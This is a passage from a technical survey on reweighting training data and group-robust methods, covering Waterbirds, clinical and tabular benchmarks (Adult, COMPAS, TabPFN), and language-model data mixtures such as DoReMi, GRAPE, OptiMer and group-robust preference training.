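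Real networks gave similar results. On the new version of Waterbirds, training on equal groups gave an adjusted accuracy of 95.3%, and the best tenth of the mixtures scored between 95.9% and 96.6%. This gap exaggerates the advantage of the best mixtures because they were picked from 343 single runs. Top mixtures scored between 95.4% and 96.5% when repeated with three random seeds, so at least some still did slightly better than equal groups. A vision transformer trained on the mixtures that were best for ResNet-50 scored between 95.8% and 97.3%, compared with 96.1% when trained on equal groups.

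Balancing groups exactly can do harm when one group is tiny. One training set in *Guiding Data Allocation* had groups of 1,124, 28, 6,404 and 1,444 images. Balancing it by repetition meant repeating each of the 28 images about 229 times. Adjusted accuracy was then 76.8% and worst-group accuracy 36.6%, almost the same as with no balancing. A mixture derived from the theory repeated the 28 images only about 31 times and kept two groups much smaller than the others. It reached 82.1% adjusted accuracy and 54.1% worst-group accuracy. The paper also reports a comparison based on discarding examples, but one of its figures must be wrong, because the worst-group accuracy for ordinary balancing (83.7%) is higher than the mean of the group accuracies (77.7%).

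The theory can also guide the collection of new data. In 12 comparisons, adding examples in the direction it recommended gave worst-group accuracy 1.4 to 12.2 points higher than moving the same dataset toward balance. The comparisons used starting mixtures for which the theory predicted a clear advantage, so the gain would often be smaller with other mixtures.

If the peak is as flat around other targets as it is around equal proportions, a forecast can be useful without being very accurate. That holds in the regression, but the image and text experiments don't test it because all their test sets were balanced.

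## Results on clinical and tabular data

Tabular data have one row per patient, borrower or taxi ride and one column per recorded fact. Developers can often look up the target mixture for such data. A census gives the age, sex and race of a region's residents, and a hospital's records give the same details for its patients. Photographs of birds have no such reference population, so the image benchmarks mostly used equal shares.

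Developers can also use patient records to match the target on more than group shares. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* covers clinical prediction models developed by giving more weight to patients who resemble those at the target hospital. Some of these methods need only the target patients' characteristics, not their outcomes. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* describes a simple version that pools the patients from two hospitals, fits a logistic regression to predict which hospital each patient came from, and weights each source patient by the odds of belonging to the target hospital. A source patient with a 75% predicted probability of coming from the target hospital gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*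 also multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two sample sizes. The weights are correct only if patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals.

A target taken from records can go out of date. For example, how often doctors order each combination of tests may change with clinical practice. Konti and colleagues give this as one reason to use group DRO.

Groups in tabular data are usually defined by demographics rather than by a misleading cue such as an image background. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) point out in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* that tables often record race, sex or income directly, and that people often report these attributes themselves. In image datasets, annotators may have to guess them.

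Attributes such as age and sex are often among the model's inputs too, which lets a flexible model treat the groups differently.

### Robust training on hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested whether robust training helps groups of patients. They used three databases and five prediction tasks:

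| Database | Patients | Predicted outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford hospitals) | 212,140 | death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care at one hospital) | 21,139 | death in hospital |
| eICU (intensive care across the US) | 30,680 | death in hospital |

One study grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity. It compared ERM on all patients with four alternatives: training a separate model for each group, balanced sampling, choosing the stopping point and settings by the worst group's results, and five versions of group DRO.

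None of the alternatives consistently beat ERM. For readmission and both intensive-care tasks, Pfohl and colleagues report no improvement for any group. For long stays, separate models and some versions of group DRO improved overall calibration but not the loss.

The remaining task, predicting deaths at Stanford, had room for improvement, but the gains were few and small. The ERM model had an AUC of 0.827, so it gave a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor 82.7% of the time. The AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.89 across age groups. Balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients, and choosing settings by the worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC by 0.007 without raising the worst group's. With so many combinations of method, group and measure, chance alone would produce some significant results.

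When the groups were defined by age, group DRO raised the loss and calibration error and lowered the AUC, particularly for younger patients. Differences in death rates may explain this. About 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that predicted each group's death rate for everyone in it would have a loss of 0.037 for the younger patients and 0.170 for the older ones. Group DRO therefore concentrates on the oldest patients even if the model could do little better for them. A version that subtracted this baseline loss from each group's loss, much as regret does, harmed the younger groups least.

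Pfohl and colleagues' results come close to a case where one model is best for every group and knowing the target wouldn't change which model to choose. The results are limited, though, because most of the groups were large and none combined two attributes. The models received age, sex and, at Stanford, race as inputs, so they could already treat the groups differently. The study also trained group DRO with the network size, learning rate and dropout rate that suited ERM, although earlier experiments had shown how much group DRO depends on regularisation.

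### Weighting Adult and COMPAS toward a balanced target

Asiaee and Aryan tested importance weighting with a known target on two standard datasets. In Adult, the task is to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In COMPAS, the task is to predict from criminal defendants' records whether they reoffend within two years. The groups were women and men in Adult, and Black and other defendants in COMPAS. They selected the data so that women or Black defendants made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set and half of the test set.

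They compared ERM, full importance weighting and shrinkage, the partial correction they recommend based on their theorem. The table shows accuracy on the target mixture, averaged over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Minority share in training | ERM | Full weighting | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| Adult | 30% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| COMPAS | 10% | 65.2% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
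| COMPAS | 30% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 66.6% |

Most differences are under one point. The exception is COMPAS with a 10% training share, where shrinkage beat ERM by 1.6 points and full weighting beat ERM by 1.3. Shrinkage was never more than 0.3 points ahead of full weighting. On Adult at a 10% share, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 83.5% with ERM, 84.0% with full weighting and 84.2% with shrinkage.

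The models in these experiments used only five inputs on Adult and two on COMPAS. Full weighting adds little random error when there are so few coefficients to estimate, so shrinkage had little error to reduce.

The gains over ERM were probably small because the groups have similar best models. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained XGBoost on the largest demographic group in each of five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and tested it on the smallest. In Adult, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. On all five datasets, the error was close to the lowest XGBoost could reach for the smallest group. If a model trained only on white men works nearly as well as possible for non-white women, changing the share of women in training can't matter much.

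Asiaee and Aryan also tried an extreme case on Adult, with women making up 1% of a small training set and half of the test set.

| Training examples | Women among them | ERM | Full weighting | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 5 | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

Full weighting did worse than ERM at every size. It reduced the effective sample size to about 40 with 1,000 examples and to about eight with 200. Shrinkage avoided most of this damage but was never more than 0.2 points better than ERM. A developer with so few examples from a group could leave the data unweighted and lose almost nothing on this dataset.

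### When a fairness constraint seems to raise accuracy

Developers sometimes add a fairness constraint to training. A common one is demographic parity, which requires the model to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. A constraint can't raise the best achievable accuracy on the target, because it only rules out models that training could otherwise produce. Some studies still find that a constrained model is more accurate than an unconstrained one.

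Asiaee and Aryan argue that this can happen because the unconstrained model was trained for the wrong mixture. Suppose demographic parity lowers accuracy on the target by one point, while ERM loses two points because its training data contain too few women. If the constraint effectively gives women enough weight in training to recover those two points, the constrained model will be one point more accurate than ERM but one point less accurate than a model weighted for the target.

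They therefore recommend correcting the mixture before measuring how much a fairness constraint reduces performance. To show why, they trained on 1,000 Adult records, 5% of them from women, and tested on a balanced mixture. ERM reached 74.8%, the constrained model 76.2% and shrinkage 77.5%. The constraint appears to gain 1.4 points against ERM but to lose 1.3 points against shrinkage.

The argument is sound, but the demonstration is less convincing. In the extreme test above, ERM reached 82.3% on the same dataset with the same number of examples and even fewer women, which is hard to reconcile with 74.8%. A wrong mixture can hide the accuracy lost to fairness only if the mixture also reduces accuracy a lot. In the main Adult experiment, ERM was only 0.3 points below shrinkage at a 10% training share, while demographic parity reduced accuracy by 4.6 points.

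*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that reweighting for fairness roughly halved the gap in positive predictions between two groups with different event rates, partly by reducing positive predictions for the group with the higher rate. When that group was the minority, its share of positive predictions fell from 12.6% to 11.1%. If a positive prediction leads to extra care, fewer people in the group with the greater need would receive it.

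### Tree models and the definition of a group

Gardner and colleagues compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, training more than 340,000 configurations. The models included group DRO and other robust methods, three fairness methods, and four methods that combine many decision trees, such as XGBoost and random forests. The tree methods minimised average loss, with no special objective for small groups.

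Tree methods matched or beat the robust and fairness methods in worst-group accuracy on all eight datasets, apart from two differences that were not statistically significant. They also took much less computing time to tune. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on a single processor, while 3,250 runs of one robust method took 58 days of GPU time.

Gardner and colleagues used robust objectives only with neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of the objective with that of the model, and doesn't show that robust objectives are useless on tables. Group DRO needs a model that can learn by gradient descent, and standard tree methods don't learn that way.

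The result also depends on how groups are defined. Each group combined two demographic attributes, such as race and sex, but not the label, so a model can score well on a group while missing most people in it with the rarer label. Across datasets and methods, the median correlation between overall and worst-group accuracy was 0.87, so improving one usually improved the other.

The results differ when groups are defined by both an attribute and the label. Using such groups on five datasets, Kim and colleagues found an average worst-group accuracy of 46.0% for XGBoost, compared with 71.8% for a neural network trained with group DRO. The groups also included the label in the four medical datasets in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, where reweighting the classes helped. Developers should therefore check a tree model's accuracy on each label within each group before relying on its robustness.

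### Robust adaptation of tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is pretrained on many tables and can make predictions on a new one without further training. TabPFN, the main model Kim and colleagues studied, takes all the labelled rows and the row to predict as input. It gives each labelled row an attention weight, and the predicted probability of a class is the total weight on the rows with that label. The training mixture can therefore affect predictions even though no parameters change.

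This helps explain the result of the simulation described earlier, where majority groups supplied 90% of the labelled rows and TabPFN's worst-group accuracy was about 31%, against a group mean of about 66%. For a typical test row from a minority group, only 23% of the attention went to labelled rows from the same group, compared with 97% for majority rows.

Kim and colleagues corrected this with group DRO, but without known groups:

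1. They clustered the training rows within each class, using TabPFN's internal representation of each row. On real data this gave two clusters per class, or four estimated groups.
2. They used 70% of the rows as labelled examples for TabPFN and the other 30% to measure each group's loss.
3. They ran group DRO on these losses, changing only a small network that helps set the attention weights. It has 8,320 parameters, about 0.016% of the model.

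In the simulation, this raised the typical minority row's attention to its own group from 23% to 56%.

The real data were five datasets (Adult and four others, on bank deposits, credit-card defaults, online purchases and taxi rides) and income records from three US states. The table averages results over the five datasets and, separately, over the three states, with training and testing in the same state. TabICL, another foundation model, received labelled examples selected to balance the groups.

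| Method | Five datasets, adjusted | Five datasets, worst group | Three states, adjusted | Three states, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 73.8% | 47.9% | 79.6% | 66.8% |
| TabPFN, group DRO, estimated groups | 79.3% | 72.6% | 79.2% | 71.1% |
| TabPFN, group DRO, true groups | 79.3% | 73.7% | 79.9% | 77.2% |
| TabICL, balanced examples, true groups | 80.1% | 72.0% | 79.9% | 76.1% |

On the five datasets, group DRO with estimated groups raised worst-group accuracy by 24.6 points and adjusted accuracy by 5.6 points. In the three states, it raised worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points but lowered adjusted accuracy by 0.4 points. Fine-tuning the same small network with ERM left worst-group accuracy on the five datasets at 47.3%, so the gain there came from the robust training procedure rather than fine-tuning alone.

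The last two rows compare group DRO with balancing when the true groups are known. Group DRO did slightly better on the worst group, and balancing did as well or slightly better on adjusted accuracy. This fits their objectives, although the base models differ and the gaps are small.

Adjusted accuracy doesn't show whether a model gets worse on the original mixture. In the online-shopping data, about 85% of visits end without a purchase. Suppose a model is right on 97% of these visits and 62% of the visits with a purchase, which gives an adjusted accuracy of 79.5% and an average accuracy of about 92%. If robust training brings both rates to 86%, adjusted accuracy rises by 6.5 points and average accuracy falls by about 6. These made-up rates give roughly the adjusted accuracies that Kim and colleagues found on this dataset before and after adaptation, so average accuracy may well have fallen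 in their experiment too.

Adjusting TabPFN's predicted probabilities to match the target share of each class might also have achieved some of the gain, with less computation. That share is known because each test weights the two classes equally. The 30 baselines don't include this adjustment for a balanced target.

Using estimated groups can also lower worst-group accuracy. In Massachusetts, group DRO lowered it from 77.0% to 70.9% with estimated groups but raised it to 79.3% with true groups. Worst-group accuracy also depended on the number of clusters, falling on the five datasets from 72.6% with two clusters per class to 61.4% with eight. A developer who has demographic labels should use them, at least to check the result.

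### When the relation between inputs and labels changes

Everything so far assumes that the data within each group stay the same. Liu and colleagues tested how often this kind of assumption fails when a model moves to a new place or time. They trained 22 kinds of model on tables about income, health insurance, house moves, traffic accidents and taxi rides. They then split each drop in accuracy into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

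Accuracy fell by more than eight points in 169 pairs of training and target populations. In 87% of these pairs, a change in the relation between the features and the outcome accounted for more than half of the drop. Liu and colleagues suspect that tables are prone to such changes because they leave out facts that affect the outcome. For example, a person's age, job and education don't determine their income, whereas a photograph of a bird usually contains what is needed to identify it.

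Suppose that 80% of people with a certain age, job and education earn more than $50,000 in California, but only 30% do in Puerto Rico. A model that predicts a high income for them is right 80% of the time in California and 30% in Puerto Rico. If it predicts a low income instead, it is right 20% of the time in California and 70% in Puerto Rico. No single prediction is best in both places, so a model that does better on one target has to do worse on the other.

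Importance weighting by age, job and education can't correct this. It changes how many such people the training data represent, but 80% of them still have a high income, so the method's guarantee doesn't apply. Group DRO's guarantee doesn't apply either, because it limits the loss only on mixtures of the Californian groups, and the Puerto Rican population isn't one of those mixtures.

The rankings of the methods changed from one shift to another. Robust methods did well on some shifts, such as from taxi rides in New York to those in Bogotá, and poorly on others. Methods that balanced the groups or classes did about as well as plain XGBoost. Accuracy on the training population was also a poor guide to accuracy on the target. Across all models and settings, accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues created a shift mainly in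 people's ages within California, the figure was 84%.

Using validation data from the target helped more than changing the selection rule. In the shift from California to Puerto Rico, choosing settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy or the gap between groups made little difference when the validation data came from California. Choosing them by accuracy on Puerto Rican data substantially improved both the robust methods and the tree models.

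Adding a missing variable can sometimes turn a change in the relation between inputs and outcome into a change in how common certain inputs are. XGBoost's accuracy was 81.4% in California and 71.8% in Puerto Rico. After Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency to the inputs, the accuracies were 81.5% and 79.7%. One explanation is that people with the same job, education and English proficiency have similar chances of a high income in both places, but fewer people in Puerto Rico speak English well. If so, weighting by English proficiency might work where weighting by the original inputs could not. Adding English proficiency made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

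New labelled data from the target also help, especially if the developer collects them where the relation has changed most. Liu and colleagues found that college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education were among those most affected in Puerto Rico. Adding data from 250 people in the affected part of the population improved accuracy more than adding data from 250 people chosen at random.

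Data from other places are less dependable. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added intensive-care data from other hospitals to a target hospital's training set. At one target hospital, every added source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients but reduced it for patients of other races. The number of patients from a group in a source did not predict whether adding that source would help the group.

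## Language models: data mixtures and preference data

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus that combines sources such as web pages, code and scientific papers. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled with the one a person preferred. Developers can weight the data at each stage. They usually weight sources in pretraining, single examples in fine-tuning and groups of people in preference training. Wu (2026) notes in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* that web corpora contain too little technical text and too little text in rarer languages, and that fine-tuning datasets often overrepresent popular tasks.

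In the image and tabular benchmarks, developers measured accuracy on the same groups they reweighted. In pretraining, a developer weights sources, such as GitHub, but cares about tasks, such as answering science questions, and usually no source consists of examples of that task. The developer can't divide each source's share of the target by its share of the training data, because a science exam isn't a mixture of those sources. The developer has to estimate how much each source helps with each task.

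Pretraining also usually uses each text only once, so the model can't fit every example perfectly, and the weights keep their effect. Fine-tuning a large model for several passes over a few thousand examples is closer to the image benchmarks, where weights could lose their effect.

### Pretraining for one target task

CRISP, which Grangier and colleagues published in 2025, stays closest to importance weighting. It divides the corpus into clusters of similar text, assigns each example of the target task to the nearest cluster, and samples the clusters in the resulting proportions. If 400 of 1,000 target questions are nearest to a cluster of science texts, that cluster supplies 40% of the training data. Because the clusters serve as the groups being weighted, CRISP works best when the text within each cluster resembles the target examples assigned to it.

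DoGE, from Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi, estimates a source's usefulness from gradients instead of similarity. It takes the inner product of the gradient on a batch from the source and the gradient on a batch from the target task. For a small learning rate, a training step on the source lowers the target loss by about the learning rate times this inner product. DoGE gives more weight to sources with a high inner product and updates the weights during training. A helpful source can therefore gain weight even if its text looks nothing like the target.

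*Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization* (2023) describes the same division in earlier work. Some methods fixed the weights before training, for example with a classifier that separates target text from general text, while others adjusted them during training.

The target can also be another model. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) sets each source's weight in proportion to

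reference share × exp((base model's loss − target model's loss) / τ)

This is the formula for the divergence penalty, except that the gap between the two models replaces the loss. The resulting mixtures brought a 124-million-parameter model closer to Google's Gemma-2B than the corpus's original proportions did. Distillation, which trains directly on the target model's predictions, still worked better where it was possible.

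### DoReMi and excess loss

A developer without a target task can protect the worst-off source. Ordinary group DRO would favour text that is inherently hard to predict. DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this in three steps:

1. It trains a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. It trains a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss on a source minus the reference model's loss there.
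3. It averages the source weights over the proxy's training run and uses them as a fixed mixture for a large model.

Suppose the proxy model has a loss of 3.0 on web pages and 1.2 on code, while the reference model has 2.95 and 1.0. Group DRO would give more weight to web pages, where the proxy's loss is higher. DoReMi gives more weight to code, where the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's by 0.2, compared with 0.05 on web pages. This excess loss resembles regret, but it is measured against the reference model's loss rather than the lowest achievable loss, so a poor reference model can lead to poor weights.

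Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, argue that DoReMi's weights fluctuate so strongly from batch to batch that it needs a long, compute-heavy run to get a stable average. Their alternative, ByDoRe, learns a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single mixture. They compared the two with RegMix, which trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a regression to predict the best one. They used each method to choose a mixture with small models, then trained a one-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in those proportions. They scored each of these larger models by its mean accuracy on 13 tasks.

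| Mixture | 17 sources | GitHub code and Enron emails | Computation for the 17-source search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 45.75% | 37.72% | none |
| DoReMi | 47.94% | 38.18% | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| RegMix | 48.22% | 33.15% | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| ByDoRe | 48.14% | 38.35% | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations |

The paper reports 48.50% for ByDoRe in the first column, but ByDoRe's 13 task scores average 48.14%, slightly below RegMix. DoReMi was within 0.3 points of the best method in both cases but used 87 times as much compute as ByDoRe. The results therefore support the criticism of DoReMi's compute use much more than any criticism of its mixtures.

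DoReMi also outperformed default proportions in an independent test. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, reimplemented it and pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6 and 30 billion tokens. With both amounts of data, DoReMi improved the model's predictions of text and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

RegMix's collapse in the second case shows the risk of choosing a mixture from small training runs. RegMix assumes that the best mixture for a small run is also best for a large one, but Yuan and colleagues found that the ranking of some sources reversed when they trained on ten times as much data. As in the image experiments, sampling the sources in the chosen proportions lowered validation loss faster than sampling them equally and weighting their losses, as An and colleagues' analysis of resampling would suggest.

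### GRAPE and the slowest task

Most developers want a language model to do well on several tasks. DoGE can handle this by giving every task equal weight, but a task that improves slowly may then fall behind. Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, apply group DRO to the tasks and use the result to set the weights of the sources. Training starts with equal weights for both and alternates between three steps:

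1. Train the model on the current mixture of sources, for 100 steps in the main experiments.
2. For each task, estimate the rate of improvement, which is the fall in loss from one training step divided by the current loss. Multiply the task's weight by exp(−rate/μ), where μ controls how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
3. For each source, estimate how much a training step on that source alone would improve the tasks, using the task weights. Multiply the source's weight by exp(improvement/μ) and rescale.

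An invented example with two sources and two tasks shows how the steps interact. The table gives the rate of improvement from a step on each source.

| Training data | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 3% | 0% |
| Source 2 | 1% | 2% |
| Equal mixture | 2% | 1% |

With equal task weights, both sources give an average improvement of 1.5% per step, so there is no reason to change the mixture. GRAPE gives task B more weight because it is improving more slowly. With μ = 0.01, one update moves the task weights to 27% for A and 73% for B. The weighted improvement is then 0.8% for source 1 and 1.7% for source 2, so the next source update changes the mixture to 28% source 1 and 72% source 2. Task A now improves by 1.6% per step and task B by 1.4%. The slower task improves fastest with 25% source 1 and 75% source 2, where both tasks improve by 1.5% per step.

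The extra gradients add about 15% to the computation with seven sources and six tasks. The same formula gives 28% for the 20 sources in the main experiment.

In that experiment, Fan and colleagues trained models from scratch, with 125 million parameters on 1.6 billion tokens and with 0.7 billion parameters on 7.8 billion tokens. The six target tasks were ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ (science questions), PIQA (everyday physics), LogiQA (logic) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). CRISP, which optimizes for one target, pooled all six tasks into one, while RegMix and DoGE optimized for the average across tasks.

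| Method | Mean accuracy, 125M | Tasks above equal weights | Mean accuracy, 0.7B | Tasks above equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal source weights | 40.9% | – | 48.1% | – |
| RegMix | 41.0% | 4 of 6 | not tested | – |
| CRISP | 42.0% | 4 of 6 | not tested | – |
| DoGE | 42.5% | 5 of 6 | 48.7% | 3 of 6 |
| GRAPE | 44.2% | 5 of 6 | 49.6% | 6 of 6 |

On the larger model, DoGE raised accuracy on the three science tasks but lowered it on the other three by 1.0 to 2.6 points. GRAPE did not lower accuracy on any task, although its gain on LogiQA was only 0.01 points. Some of these differences mean little, because random guessing among four answers would give 25%, and the smaller models scored between 23% and 30% on ARC-Challenge, LogiQA and HellaSwag. GRAPE's advantage on the smaller models came mainly from ARC-Easy (47.1% against 40.7% for equal weights) and SciQ (74.4% against 67.5%).

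GRAPE also beat DoGE on average accuracy, which is surprising because DoGE optimises the average improvement across tasks, while GRAPE optimises the improvement of the slowest task. One possible reason is that tasks with large losses can dominate DoGE's plain average of gradients, whereas GRAPE divides each task's improvement by its loss. Because the methods also differ in this way, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of protecting the slowest task.

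A second experiment used six source languages, including English, French and Russian, and eight target languages not in the training data, including Turkish, Polish and Ukrainian. GRAPE reached a lower loss than equal weights and DoGE on all eight. RegMix improved results on most of them but worsened results on Dutch and Danish. CRISP improved results only on Turkish and worsened them on the other seven. CRISP's results here are weak evidence against single-target weighting in general, because a developer who cared about one language would give CRISP that language alone. On the reasoning tasks, CRISP had the highest LogiQA score of any method, 29.7%, after giving much of its weight to texts about software.

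GRAPE can also concentrate on a task it can't improve. Once a task's loss reaches its minimum, its rate of improvement is zero, so its weight keeps growing relative to the others. Dividing by the current loss doesn't prevent this. In the language experiment, Turkish, which has no close relative among the sources, kept a high weight throughout. For the larger reasoning model, the weights also ended up concentrated on a single hard task, much as group DRO's weights can collapse onto one group.

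### Choosing the mixture after training

All these methods fix the mixture before or during an expensive training run. Song and Utiyama (2026), in *OPTIMER*, postpone the choice. They start from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, and train a separate copy on one billion tokens from each source. Subtracting the original parameters from a trained copy gives a vector that records what training on that source changed. The final model is

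original parameters + a₀ × instruction vector + a₁ × vector₁ + … + aₙ × vectorₙ

where the instruction vector is the difference between Google's instruction-following version of the model and the original. An automatic search tries 100 sets of multipliers, tests each merged model on a small sample of questions, and keeps the best. This resembles averaging separate intercepts in the regression, but it works only if the changes from different sources interfere little with each other.

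The usual alternative is to train one model on all the sources mixed together. Song and Utiyama mixed them in equal proportions and also retrained with proportions derived from OptiMer's multipliers. The table shows mean scores across nine measures of English, Japanese, Chinese, mathematics and programming.

| Sources | Equal mixture | Mixture from OptiMer | OptiMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, mathematics | 67.9 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
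| Japanese, code | 67.2 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Japanese, Chinese, mathematics | 63.7 | 68.7 | 70.4 |

The search took 8.6 hours, compared with 129 hours for a single training run on mixed data. Training the separate copies takes as much compute in total as one run on the mixture. But we can't conclude from the scores that the method found a good combination of sources. A model trained on Japanese alone and merged with the instruction vector scored 70.2, higher than OptiMer did with either pair of sources. In the last row, more than half of OptiMer's lead came from HumanEval, a programming test, although none of the three sources was code. The score on Japanese didn't improve. OptiMer also tuned the instruction vector's multiplier for each combination, while the mixed-data models all used 0.6. Song and Utiyama acknowledge that mixtures from DoReMi or RegMix could narrow the gap.

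Postponing the choice does let a developer build several models from the same training runs. Song and Utiyama searched four times with the same sources (English, mathematics, Japanese and Chinese), each time for a different target:

| Target of the search | English | Mathematics | Japanese | Chinese | HumanEval | Mean of nine measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.1 | 82.5 | 69.6 | 62.9 | 44.5 | 67.0 |
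| Mathematics | 63.4 | 82.9 | 68.5 | 59.0 | 4.9 | 60.1 |
| Japanese | 68.0 | 84.7 | 73.4 | 62.9 | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| Chinese | 64.5 | 72.7 | 40.8 | 63.6 | 11.6 | 49.8 |

(The last column is calculated from the nine published scores, because the averages printed in the paper don't match them.) Compared with the model tuned for Japanese, the one tuned for Chinese was less than a point better on Chinese and 33 points worse on Japanese, and the one tuned for mathematics was worse even at mathematics. A search for a single target doesn't limit the damage to other abilities, so a developer should include in the search any ability the model has to keep.

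### Fine-tuning toward a validation set

In fine-tuning, developers often weight each example separately and adjust the weights while the model trains. To do this, they need a small, trusted set of examples from the target task. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) points out that selecting data is a special case of weighting in which every weight is zero or one.

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) developed an early version of this approach. At each step, it compares the gradient of each training example in the batch with the gradient on the trusted set. Examples whose gradients point the opposite way get zero weight, and the rest are weighted in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. If three examples have inner products of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, their weights are 75%, 25% and 0%. DoGE applies much the same calculation to whole data sources.

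ADAPT (ICLR 2026) also weights examples online by their similarity to a validation set. It concludes, according to its title as cited in *DRIVE* (2026), that online reweighting generalises better than offline methods, which finalise the data before training. In a similar result for data selection, Liang and colleagues found that methods that chose examples during training gave higher MMLU accuracy than training on the full dataset, for models with three and seven billion parameters.

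Computing the scores that set the weights can take a lot of compute. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) estimates how much training on an example would lower the loss on held-out data, and recalculates the weights as the model changes. It scales the scores between the lowest and highest in the batch instead of using an exponential formula, which can exaggerate small differences.

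These methods all optimize for performance on the validation set. An ability that the set doesn't test can get worse without affecting the weights, as programming did in the OptiMer searches. A developer could add examples of other abilities to the set, but would then have to decide how much each ability should count, which is again a choice between a target mixture and the worst case.

### Toward safe data and away from harmful data

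Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training, even when the new data look harmless. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) uses weights to prevent this. It needs a small set of safe examples from the user's own task and a larger set of harmful examples, and it chooses weights for the user's data that minimise

(1 − λ) × distance to the safe set − λ × distance to the harmful set

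The distance comes from optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one collection of points into another. Each point is the original model's internal representation of an example. Importance weighting has no equivalent of the second term, because it can match the training data to a target but can't push the data away from something else.

The main experiments used 5,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. They also used 50 safe and 5,000 harmful reference examples, with λ = 0.5. After finding the weights, the method discards the lowest-weighted fifth of the data and fine-tunes on the rest. The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a general instruction dataset. Another language model scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and helpfulness out of 5.

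| Method | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.426 | 3.76 |
| DSIR (importance resampling) | 0.235 | 3.81 |
| Safe set only | 0.224 | 3.78 |
| Harmful set only | 0.441 | 3.78 |
| Both sets | 0.197 | 3.90 |
| Both sets, with general safe examples | 0.543 | 3.82 |

Moving toward the safe set accounts for most of the improvement. DSIR, an existing method that uses importance weights to resample data toward a target, did nearly as well. Moving away from the harmful set didn't help by itself. The choice of target matters a lot: when the safe examples came from a general safety dataset instead of the user's task, the model became more harmful than with ordinary fine-tuning (last row).

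Discarding data also seems to matter more than weighting what remains. Without the final weights, harmfulness was 0.205, close to the full method's 0.197. The weights have little effect because their formula takes the exponential of numbers that add up to one over 5,000 examples, so an example whose number is ten times the average counts only about 0.2% more than an average one.

Performance on the user's own task usually fell only slightly. On news classification, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.9%, while harmfulness fell from 0.291 to 0.054. With Qwen3-8B, helpfulness on a mathematics dataset fell from 3.61 to 3.47. But the harmful test prompts came from the same collection as the harmful training examples, so the experiments provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

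### Group-robust preference training

Preference training often uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate model of what people like. For a pair of responses, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response])

Each log-ratio compares the model's current probability of a response with its probability before preference training. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls as the model shifts probability toward the preferred response.

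DPO minimises the average of this loss, so people who supply more of the pairs have more influence. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, instead minimise the highest average loss of any group. They call the method GRPO, a name it shares with an unrelated reinforcement-learning method. Their algorithm uses the group DRO update but draws pairs in their natural proportions and divides by group size to compensate. Their proof of convergence assumes that only the last layer is trained, and its error bound grows as the smallest group shrinks. Training needs up to 20 times as many steps to reach the same bound when the smallest group has 1% of the pairs as when it has 20%.

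Groups can also be tasks, such as being helpful and being harmless. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) addresses adaptive data mixing for preference training on several tasks.

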